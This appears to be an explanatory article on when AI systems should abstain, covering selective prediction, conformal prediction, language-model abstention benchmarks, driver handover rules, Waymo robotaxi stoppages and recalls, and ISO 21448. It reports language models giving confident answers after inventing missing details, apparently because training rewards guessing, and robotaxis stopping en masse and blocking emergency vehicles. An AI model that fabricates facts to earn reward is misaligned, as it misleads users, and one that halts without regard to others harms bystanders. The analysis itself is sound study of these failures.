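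The cost of abstaining can also vary with the input x, so *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x). For example, stopping a car does almost no harm in an empty car park but can do a great deal in front of a fire engine.

### Coverage and selective risk

People may not agree on a value for c. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, whose work from 2010 onwards shaped the modern theory of selective prediction, described an abstaining system with two other quantities. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains, and let e(x) be 1 if its answer would be wrong and 0 if right. Then

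coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[e(x) g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 photographs. Its top probability is 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 or 0.60, with 200 photographs at each level. The probabilities are accurate, so the groups contain 2, 10, 20, 40 and 80 errors, respectively. The last column adds up the errors and the abstentions, with c = 0.15.

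| Lowest probability answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100% | 15.2% | 152 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 9.0% | 102 |
| 0.90 | 60% | 5.3% | 92 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 3.0% | 102 |
| 0.99 | 20% | 1.0% | 122 |

Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.85, which gives the third row, and that row does have the lowest cost.

A selective risk means little without the coverage. This classifier's 1% error rate leaves out the 800 photographs it skipped. Research on eye screening has similar omissions. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 31 studies left out ungradable images when reporting their results.

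### Confident errors

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far from correct, and that they proposed separate thresholds for different classes. Separate thresholds can help with estimation errors that stay the same over time, but a shift in the data changes the errors.

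Suppose the classifier starts receiving photographs from a new camera. It still gives 200 of them a top probability of 0.99, 200 a probability of 0.95 and so on, but now 60, 70 and 80 answers in the top three groups are wrong. The rule still answers 600 photographs, but 210 of the answers are wrong, so selective risk rises from 5.3% to 35%. Coverage is still 60%, so an operator who watches only coverage will see no change. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduces selective risk only to 30%.

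The softmax function shows how this can happen. With two labels, the top probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between the logits. A difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. If the new camera's stronger contrast doubles the logits, the difference becomes 4 and the probability rises to 0.98. With c = 0.1, the classifier abstains on the first image and answers on the second, even though the second may be less like its training data.

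An out-of-distribution detector can catch some of these inputs but, as Li and colleagues found, will miss many others.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, gives a guarantee that holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong. The system outputs a set of labels instead of one. A common version works like this:

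1. Set aside n labelled examples and keep them out of training.
2. Give each example a score, equal to 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the true label.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An image with probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05 gets two labels, which the system can treat as a reason to abstain.

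The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α. With α = 0.1, this holds because a new example from the same source as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the scores are ranked, so its score has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A bad model still satisfies the guarantee, but its sets are large and not very useful.

The 90% is an average over all inputs, so the rate can be lower for the inputs on which the system acts. Suppose the system acts only when the set has a single label, which happens half the time, and the larger sets always contain the true label. All the misses are then among the single-label sets, so 20% of the system's actions are based on a wrong label.

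The proof also assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 99 old examples and the new one is equally likely. That assumption fails when a car calibrated on dry roads drives into snow. Scores on snowy images will tend to be higher, so more than 10% of the sets will miss the true label, and the system may still output confident single labels. Some versions can correct for a measured shift, but not for conditions that nobody foresaw. The guarantee is therefore useful only inside the operating limits.

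### Do language models abstain when they should?

A language model can abstain in many ways, such as saying that it doesn't know or asking for a missing detail. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight.

Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others are subjective, out of date or missing information. The team made unanswerable maths and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems. A smaller language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample.

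The team tested 20 models and mainly measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models in the Llama family did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the models their developers had started from. It fell even on maths and science problems, where this training is meant to improve performance. Letting one of the models reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not improve its abstention, and made it worse on some questions. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

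*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that the reasoning models it studied internally represented whether a problem was solvable, but often failed to abstain. This is fairly encouraging, because teaching a model to act on a signal it already has should be easier than creating the signal. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without causing many needless refusals, though they doubt it fixes the underlying problem.

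These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the explanation for the scores may stay relevant for longer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so it is never worse than abstaining. In Chow's terms, the penalty for abstaining equals the penalty for an error, so c = 1 and the threshold falls to 0.

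Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first admits that it doesn't know the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 of the 40 right and scores 70. If each wrong answer lost a point, the first would still score 60 and the second would score 40. More generally, if a wrong answer loses k points, guessing pays only when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (k + 1)

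so a penalty of three points makes it worthwhile to answer only above 75% confidence.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring because they think a few extra hallucination tests cannot outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several well-known benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

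The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the problem it causes. AbstentionBench offers some support. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of one model from successive stages of training and found that abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. They suspect the reward is responsible.

As of November 2026, language models still gave most of their wrong answers without hedging. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked to, and found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedging was a poor way to tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

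By those figures, the models hedged about 17% of their answers and got about 44% of all answers wrong. A user who discarded every hedged answer would have a coverage of 83% and a selective risk of 40%, losing a sixth of the answers to lower the error rate by only about four percentage points.

Some of the questions did not specify what they referred to, so a model that answered had to guess what the user meant. Of 471 such answers, 52% were wrong, and only 27 mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption first. Otherwise, the models tended to respond with a clarifying question or answer as if nothing were missing.

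### Handing over a moving car

Abstention in a moving vehicle needs a fallback, because a car that stops steering at 130 km/h will leave the road within seconds. A chatbot can abstain without one, since answering "I don't know" leaves its user roughly where they started.

At Levels 1 and 2 the fallback is a driver who is already watching the road. At Level 3 the driver may be watching a film. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what should happen then. It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that separate the two directions of traffic and ban pedestrians and cyclists. In the version that took effect in January 2023, the system issues a "transition demand" when it needs the driver to take over:

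| Time after the demand | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The driver gets a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Any film on the car's screen stops. The system keeps driving. |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning escalates and includes something the driver can feel. |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not responded, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre and turns on the hazard lights. |
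| When the car has stopped | The system switches off. The driver cannot use it again until the next engine start. |

The system must check that the driver is available to take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and head movements, have confirmed availability in the past 30 seconds. If it cannot confirm this, it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

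During a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), a car covers 361 m in the ten seconds before the manoeuvre starts and another 163 m while braking to a stop. The system therefore has to keep driving for about 19 seconds, and more than half a kilometre, after it determines that it should stop driving. It may slow down during those ten seconds, and after a severe failure it can start the manoeuvre immediately.

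For a motorway exit or any other event known in advance, the regulation requires the system to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. For unplanned events, which include bad weather and missing lane markings, the system issues the demand when it detects them. If snow covers the lane markings, the car has to complete the whole sequence without them. It couldn't do this if the ODD ended exactly where the system stops working, so the system has to work for some distance beyond the ODD's limit or predict that it is about to cross it.

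The car should end up in a minimal risk condition. Under the regulation, this means stopping wherever reduces the risk most in the circumstances, which could be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the car's own lane. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. A car standing in a motorway lane at night may meet this standard and still be in serious danger, because the risk only has to be lower than that of the alternatives.

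### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

A Level 4 robotaxi has no driver to take over. When its software has low confidence in a decision, the car can request guidance from a remote assistant, and if that doesn't help, it can stop. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and many traffic lights, and hundreds of robotaxis needed help that evening.

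Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a power outage. Requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them, so cars were left waiting. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of junctions and other cars had to swerve around them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that mobile networks also went down, which is a problem for a fallback that needs a connection.

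Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Other accounts mention more than 1,500 stalled cars, but a Waymo spokesperson said just over 800 had entered the area, so some must have stalled more than once.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says that stopped Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand.

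KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars. That may be plenty on a normal day. Suppose each request takes a minute and each car asks for help once every two hours. The fleet then makes 25 requests a minute, and 70 assistants, if all are on duty, can handle 70. Now suppose 800 cars in a power cut each ask after every five minutes of driving. With prompt answers they would make about 133 requests a minute. The assistants can still handle only 70, so each car gets an answer about once every 11.4 minutes and spends 6.4 of those minutes standing still. At any moment about 450 of the cars are blocking the road. (Apart from the numbers of staff and cars, these figures are invented, and they ignore requests from other cities.)

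Chow's rule applies to one case at a time, with a given penalty for abstaining. Here the penalty for each car depended on how many other cars were abstaining, and a single event made all the cars' decisions uncertain at once. The stopped cars also got in each other's way. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam can require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

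Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, a much better minimal risk condition than waiting at a junction. It then gave the cars more information about power cuts so that they would abstain less and cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small. It did not say in its account how many mistakes the requests had prevented, so outsiders can't tell how much safety, if any, the company gave up.

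Changing how the cars treat dark traffic lights does not help when something else causes a mass stoppage. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymos, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026)). The mayor then asked for statewide standards for robotaxis during emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)).

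*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several robotaxis caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused its San Francisco service again. Stopping was probably right for a car that had already reached the water. Abstaining earlier would have been better, because a robotaxi that stays in its depot during a storm loses some fares but blocks nobody.

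### Eye screening in Thailand

Abstention can cause problems even when the system isn't controlling anything that moves. Google tested software for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics, where nurses photographed patients' retinas and usually waited one to two weeks for a specialist to read the photographs. The software could give a result immediately, but it rejected poor-quality photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*.

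The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's article on the work of Beede and colleagues. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph looked healthy, and sometimes wasted time retaking it.

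Previously, a specialist would have looked at the same poor photograph and might have been able to read it. When the software rejected the photograph, these patients had to travel instead of wait. The team later changed the study's protocol so that specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, says this reduced unnecessary travel and missed work. The change did not require the software to reject fewer photographs.

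*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported a larger trial with 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The software detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines those with disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight, so it does not show how many referrals were due to abstention.

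Ignoring unreadable photographs would not be safe either. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, 3,567 people had ungradable first images. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% still had ungradable images. Most of these people may not have needed a specialist, but a substantial minority did.

A referral helps only if the patient attends it. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of referred patients attended if they got the AI's result immediately, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader.

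Whether abstaining is better than guessing can depend on how many referred patients attend their appointments. Suppose 200 patients have poor photographs and 20 of them have the disease. If the software guesses, it might find 14 of the 20, and if half of those attend, seven reach a specialist. If it abstains and the clinic refers all 200, more than seven of the 20 will reach a specialist only if more than 35% attend. That seems achievable, given the Rwandan figures, but patients told only that their photograph was unreadable may be less willing to travel than patients told they have a disease.

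Software can also abstain too little. In Moga, India, human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the AI flagged only four of them (8%) (*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*). Twenty-one of the 50 had cataracts. The software's coverage was over 99%, but that included results for eyes that trained people could not assess.

### Is abstaining always the safe choice?

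There is a good argument for treating abstention as the safe default. A stopped car can usually start again, and a rejected photograph can go to a specialist, whereas the harm from a collision or a missed disease may be irreversible. "Stop if unsure" is also a simple rule for a regulator to test. A system allowed to continue while unsure has to estimate how much harm stopping would do, and that estimate could also be wrong.

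As a general claim, though, it is false. The robotaxi that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes may have been at no risk itself, but the delay could have killed someone. Abstaining is safer only when c(x) is less than the expected harm from acting, and c(x) has to include harm to people the system knows nothing about. In practice this requires several things:

- **The fallback has to work in the conditions that caused the abstention.** A manoeuvre that needs visible lane markings is no use to a car that has lost them.
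- **Whoever takes over must have the capacity to do so, even if many systems abstain at once.** Waymo's assistants could manage ordinary days and smaller power cuts, but not this one.
- **The case has to reach them.** A failed mobile network can prevent this, and so can a long journey to an eye clinic.
- **Waiting must do less harm than the errors it prevents.** This depends on the place as well as the system, since the same stop is harmless in a car park and dangerous outside a fire station.

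A developer who relies on abstention in a safety case should provide evidence for each of these, just as they would for the system's driving or diagnoses. For a fleet, that means testing what happens when hundreds of cars request help in the same ten minutes. Testing one car at a time would not have revealed the problem in San Francisco.

The conditions are much easier to meet for the question about the dog's prednisone. The owner is already in the conversation and can probably weigh the dog in a few minutes. A wrong dose could do real harm, so guessing the weight is hard to justify.

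## ISO 21448 and hazards that arise without a fault

A system can be dangerous even when it works exactly as built. Written limits, monitors and fallbacks all help with this problem. ISO 21448 gives carmakers a process for finding such dangers and choosing measures against them. It complements an older standard, ISO 26262, which covers dangers caused by faults.

### Faults and insufficiencies

Under ISO 26262, engineers identify malfunctions that could endanger people, such as a motor turning the steering the wrong way, and set a safety goal for each. They then guard against random hardware failures, such as a chip burning out, and systematic failures, such as a programming error present in every car. In both cases the system departs from its specification.

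A system can also create a hazard while working as specified. According to ISO, it may perceive its surroundings wrongly, cope badly with variations in sensor input or the environment, or make decisions that differ from what people expect. ISO calls the gaps behind such behaviour functional insufficiencies.

ISO acknowledges that these gaps could be considered systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different measures. For example, an engineer may find a coding error by comparing a program with its specification, but this comparison will not reveal that both omit an uncommon road sign.

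| What goes wrong | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| A radar chip fails and the car does not brake | ISO 26262 |
| A working camera misreads a sign | ISO 21448 |
| A driver thinks the system is on when it is off | ISO 21448 |
| An attacker takes control of the brakes | ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity |
| A lidar beam damages someone's eye | Separate standards, such as IEC 60825 |
| A driver deliberately defeats the safeguards | Outside ISO 21448, as "feature abuse" |

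ISO 21448 also leaves out airbags and stability control, for which engineers already have trusted methods. It does cover remote staff whose advice can affect a vehicle's decisions and create a hazard, so Waymo's remote assistants would fall within its scope.

### From a road sign to an injury

ISO illustrates its causal model with a car on a motorway whose automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The car brakes at "X g for Y seconds". With a few details added, the chain runs like this:

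1. A triggering condition occurs. ISO does not say what makes the sign look like a vehicle, but it might stand just beyond the crest of a hill, where it appears at the height of a car.
2. The triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, in this case the system's poor ability to tell signs from vehicles. The insufficiency was there on every earlier trip and did no damage.
3. The car shows hazardous behaviour by braking hard on an open road.
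4. This creates a hazard, a car slowing suddenly in fast traffic.
5. The hazard becomes a hazardous event if it meets a scenario in which it can hurt someone, such as another car close behind.
6. If nobody brings the event under control, harm follows.

An example with invented figures shows how much the outcome depends on the last two steps. Suppose the car brakes at 6 m/s² for 1.5 seconds, which slows it by 32 km/h, and then holds the lower speed. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard until the speeds match. By then the gap would have shrunk by 13.5 m, so the driver hits the car if the gap was 10 m at the start, but not if it was 30 m.

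Engineers can therefore interrupt this sequence at several points. They can improve how well the system recognizes signs and limit how hard or how long it brakes when it has little evidence of a vehicle.

The model also applies to components within the car, where one component's error doesn't always make the car behave wrongly. The camera's weakness with signs is a single-point insufficiency if the camera alone can start the braking. If braking also requires a radar detection, the weakness matters only when the radar is wrong too, and ISO 21448 calls it a multiple-point insufficiency. The second design is safer, but perhaps by less than it seems, because a large metal sign could both fool the camera and return a strong radar echo.

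Hazardous behaviour includes omissions. Putze and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to increase its distance from a lorry with ice on its roof. Another example is an emergency braking system failing to brake for a stopped vehicle ahead, which changes that reduce false braking can make more common.

### Gaps in the specification and limits of performance

A functional insufficiency can be in the specification or in the system's performance. ISO gives the example of an adaptive cruise control whose specification does not fully define the distance to keep from the car in front. The car may then follow too closely even though every component works as designed. The invented motorway ODD that allowed 110 km/h in mist on a wet road had the same kind of gap.

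A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor or the speed of a processor. A car has a performance insufficiency if it needs 97 m to stop but can recognise obstacles only up to 80 m away, even if its specification correctly requires it to stop in time.

The same danger can involve both limited sensing and a flawed specification. Putze and colleagues describe two ways that ice on a lorry could lead to an injury. In one, the car's sensors can barely see the ice, so the car stays too close. In the other, the ice falls and the car carries out the evasive manoeuvre in its specification, which sends it towards a vehicle in the next lane. Better sensors would fix only the first problem.

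Learned models blur this distinction because their training data partly replace the specification. For example, a lane detector that wasn't trained on snow makes the same errors in snow whether or not the written requirements include it. If the requirements include snow, the failure is a performance insufficiency, and the engineers need more data or another sensor. If they omit it, the specification is insufficient too, and somebody first has to decide whether the car should drive in snow at all.

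### Direct and indirect misuse

ISO expects manufacturers to address misuse they can reasonably foresee, and classifies it by its place in the causal chain. Direct misuse can itself trigger the hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a city and the car ignores a stop sign. Using Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic, as the driver did near Williston, also fits this description.

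Indirect misuse makes the result worse without changing what the system does. A driver who falls asleep while supervising a Level 2 system cannot correct its steering errors, but does not cause them. A passenger who unbuckles a seat belt makes a crash more severe, but no more likely.

ISO's example of indirect misuse includes a second insufficiency, in the camera that monitors the driver. An inattentive driver comes to harm only if one triggering condition makes the car steer wrongly and another makes the camera miss the inattention.

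Suppose, using invented figures, that the car steers wrongly once in 10,000 hours, drivers are inattentive 5% of the time, and the driver-monitoring camera misses 10% of inattention. If these are independent, they coincide once in two million hours. But low sun might dazzle the forward camera and lead drivers to put on sunglasses, which hide their eyes from the monitoring camera. If that camera misses 60% of inattention in low sun, the three coincide about once in 330,000 hours of driving in those conditions, even if low sun causes no extra steering errors.

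This distinction means a manufacturer cannot dismiss the sleeping driver as someone else's mistake, because the monitoring camera's failure to detect that the driver is asleep counts as an insufficiency of the car.

### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. For a motorway lane-keeping system, the four areas might look like this:

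| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: clear lines on a dry road | Area 2: snow hides the lines |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a hot-air balloon drifts over the road, and the system ignores it | Area 3: a sheet of ice slides off a lorry, before anyone has thought of this |

The developer tries to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. Tests and analysis move scenarios from area 3 to area 2, and changes to the system move them from area 2 to area 1. Discovering a scenario does not by itself improve safety, because a car that handles falling ice badly will still do so after its developers learn about the problem.

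The number of scenarios in an area is a poor measure of risk, because some occur every day and others once in ten years. The areas also apply to only one version of one system. A software update can make a familiar scenario hazardous again without anyone noticing, moving it from area 1 to area 3. "Known" means known to the developer, so a hazard can be in area 3 for one company even if its competitors, or any firefighter, could have described it. Lists like Koopman and Fratrik's help with such hazards.

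### Clauses 5 to 13 as a loop

The main part of ISO 21448 covers engineers' work from the first specification to the cars' use on the road. The last column applies each clause to the emergency braking system.

| Clause | Work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specify the function and design the system | Brake for vehicles ahead at motorway speeds |
| 6 | Identify hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable | Braking without cause could lead to a rear-end crash |
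| 7 | Look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Signs beyond a hill crest can look like vehicles |
| 8 | Modify the function to reduce the risk | Check camera detections against a map of signs |
| 9 | Plan verification and validation | Choose which signs, hills and speeds to test |
| 10 | Evaluate known scenarios | Drive past signs on hill crests |
| 11 | Evaluate unknown scenarios | Drive on ordinary roads and look for unexplained braking |
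| 12 | Decide whether the evidence supports release | Compare the results with the criteria from clause 6 |
| 13 | Monitor the system in use | Owners report braking under a new type of gantry |

The process loops because a change under clause 8 alters the specification, so the engineers return to clause 5. If the change adds a map of signs, for example, the map may be out of date, which is a new insufficiency to analyse. The engineers also go back after bad test results or reports from the road under clause 13, which the 2019 version lacked.

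Clause 6 of ISO 21448 is simpler than its counterpart in ISO 26262, which grades hazards by severity, by exposure (roughly, how often the situation arises) and by controllability (whether people can still avoid the harm). Engineers only ask whether severity and controllability are zero. If the event could hurt someone and people could not generally control it, they have to set an acceptance criterion. They do not consider exposure at this stage. Putze and colleagues consider this a step backwards, and note that the standard gives no general reason for it.

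An acceptance criterion can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, or a comparison. ISO suggests comparing an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers are used to correcting. A criterion can also require the system to be at least as good as existing ones, or require risk to be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable.

Under clause 7, the remaining risk must be lower than the acceptance criteria, and no known scenario may exist that could expose specific road users to unreasonable risk. The second condition matters because a low average risk can hide a high risk to a particular group. A car that halved total injuries but regularly failed to recognise wheelchair users might meet the first condition but would fail the second.

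Clause 9 introduces validation targets, the measurable results that engineers use to argue that they have met the criteria. The standard leaves them much freedom. Putze and colleagues found that each clause uses "shall", the word that marks a requirement, only in its list of objectives, which are fairly abstract. Clauses 6, 7 and 9 do not require anyone to quantify risk. Two manufacturers could both follow the standard and produce evidence of very different quality, so a certificate of compliance is worth little without the analysis behind it.

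### Restricting the function and what it costs

Clause 8 lists four kinds of measure. Engineers can improve the system, restrict its function, hand authority to someone else (usually a driver), or make misuse harder.

A restriction makes a system safer by making it do less. In the emergency braking example, the engineers could cut the maximum duration of automatic braking from 1.5 seconds to 0.75. The gap to the car behind would then shrink by 6.75 m, so a driver who started 10 m behind would no longer hit the braking car. But when there is a real obstacle ahead, the system would reduce the car's speed by only 16 km/h instead of 32.

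Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), which restricts where and when the system operates, is attractive because it is quick. An operator can bar a fleet from a type of road in an afternoon, while a better detector may take months to build and test. The excluded scenarios remain just as dangerous for the car, so the restriction works only if something keeps the car out of them.

For weather, this usually means acting on a forecast. Suppose a city's streets flood dangerously on five days a year, and forecasters warn of floods on 40 days, including four of those five. An operator that stops its cars at every warning loses 36 days of service unnecessarily and still has cars on the road on one day when the streets flood. Waiting for a stronger warning would reduce the lost service but leave cars on the road during more floods.

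The people who would have used the service still have to travel. If they take a taxi or drive themselves through the same storm, they bear some of the risk that the service avoided. Similarly, an operator that keeps its cars running but bars them from freeways sends them onto streets with junctions and pedestrians.

### Waymo's flood recall

In spring 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis twice for behaviour that fits the ISO 21448 model well, since no part of the cars had broken. The first recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form that manufacturers fill in, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood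 Risk* reports that the flood swept the car into a creek.

The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the "approved scope of operation" of its driving system, excluding more of the conditions in which a car might encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo applied this functional restriction to all 3,791 vehicles in the recall while it worked on a final remedy.

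The problem was mainly the car's response, since it had detected the water. Detection may have contributed, because "potentially untraversable" suggests that the car could not tell how deep the water was. But that uncertainty is a reason to stop. If only one in 50 such stretches were too deep, and losing the car were a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the expected harm from driving on would be 20 times that from stopping. These figures are also invented.

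Waymo left the space for the cause blank on the form, but the description of the defect contains a hint. The cars might slow without stopping "on higher speed roadways", which suggests that they followed a different rule on slower streets, perhaps because stopping in fast traffic is itself dangerous. If so, the cars behaved as designed, and the insufficiency was in the specification.

It is harder to determine whether the car had left its ODD, because the filing doesn't state the ODD. Waymo had to exclude "additional operating conditions" afterwards, so it had presumably allowed the car on that road in that weather. The car left its ODD on entering the flood if the ODD ruled out deep water, but stayed inside it throughout if the ODD didn't mention standing water. In either case, the decisive mistake came after the car had detected the water and before it reached it, when the car was most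 likely still inside its ODD.

The restriction soon failed. On 20 May, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road during a storm in Atlanta. CBT News' *Waymo halts Atlanta robotaxi service after vehicle drives into flooded road* quotes Waymo as saying that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that footage showed the car in water almost up to its headlights, so if its driving system did stop it, it did so too late.

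An Atlanta passenger told the local newspaper, AJC (2026), that her Waymo first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. The fallback, pulling over, led the car into the hazard. A restriction on higher-speed roads would not have prevented this, because it happened in a car park.

Waymo told AJC that it used National Weather Service alerts as one input to its monitoring. The company did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no weather-based control could predict. A car that reliably stopped for deep water would be safe whether the flood came from the weather or a burst main.

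The suspensions made Waymo's service considerably less useful. By 21 May the company had stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and its San Antonio service had been paused since late April. A few days later Semafor put the total at six cities. The November traffic jams in San Francisco that Campbell described show that floods were still a problem six months later.

### Waymo's construction-zone recalls

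The second recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. This timeline combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later news reports:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do so |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has introduced "operational mitigations" |
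| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

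The Phoenix cars had a detection problem, because they did not recognise the signs that closed the ramps. The Bay Area cases are less clear. Waymo said the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, had not recognised the construction zone, or both, but it did not say how many of the seven cars did which. Any car that recognised the cones and drove between them to avoid something else had a response problem. The June software addressed both problems by improving recognition of construction zones and giving higher priority to avoiding them. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might already be in one.

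These cars probably failed while inside their ODD and left it as a result. The invented motorway ODD in an earlier table excluded roadworks, and Waymo's may have done so too. But any car that drives on freeways will eventually approach a closed lane, so the ODD has to include the approach even if it excludes the lane itself. Excluding roadworks from the ODD keeps a car out of them only if the car can recognise them.

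Koopman writes in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo tried quick fixes for flooded roads, stopped school buses and construction zones. Each time, by his account, Waymo kept operating, more incidents followed, and a recall came only after prominent news stories. He concludes that temporary operating restrictions are hard to get right because an operator would have to track every relevant hazard in the world as it arises.

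Three failures do not show how often such restrictions fail, because successes rarely make the news. But events since June suggest that Koopman's diagnosis may be too narrow. The autumn incidents came after Waymo had replaced the quick fix with new software that it presented as the final remedy. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that the next day one tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

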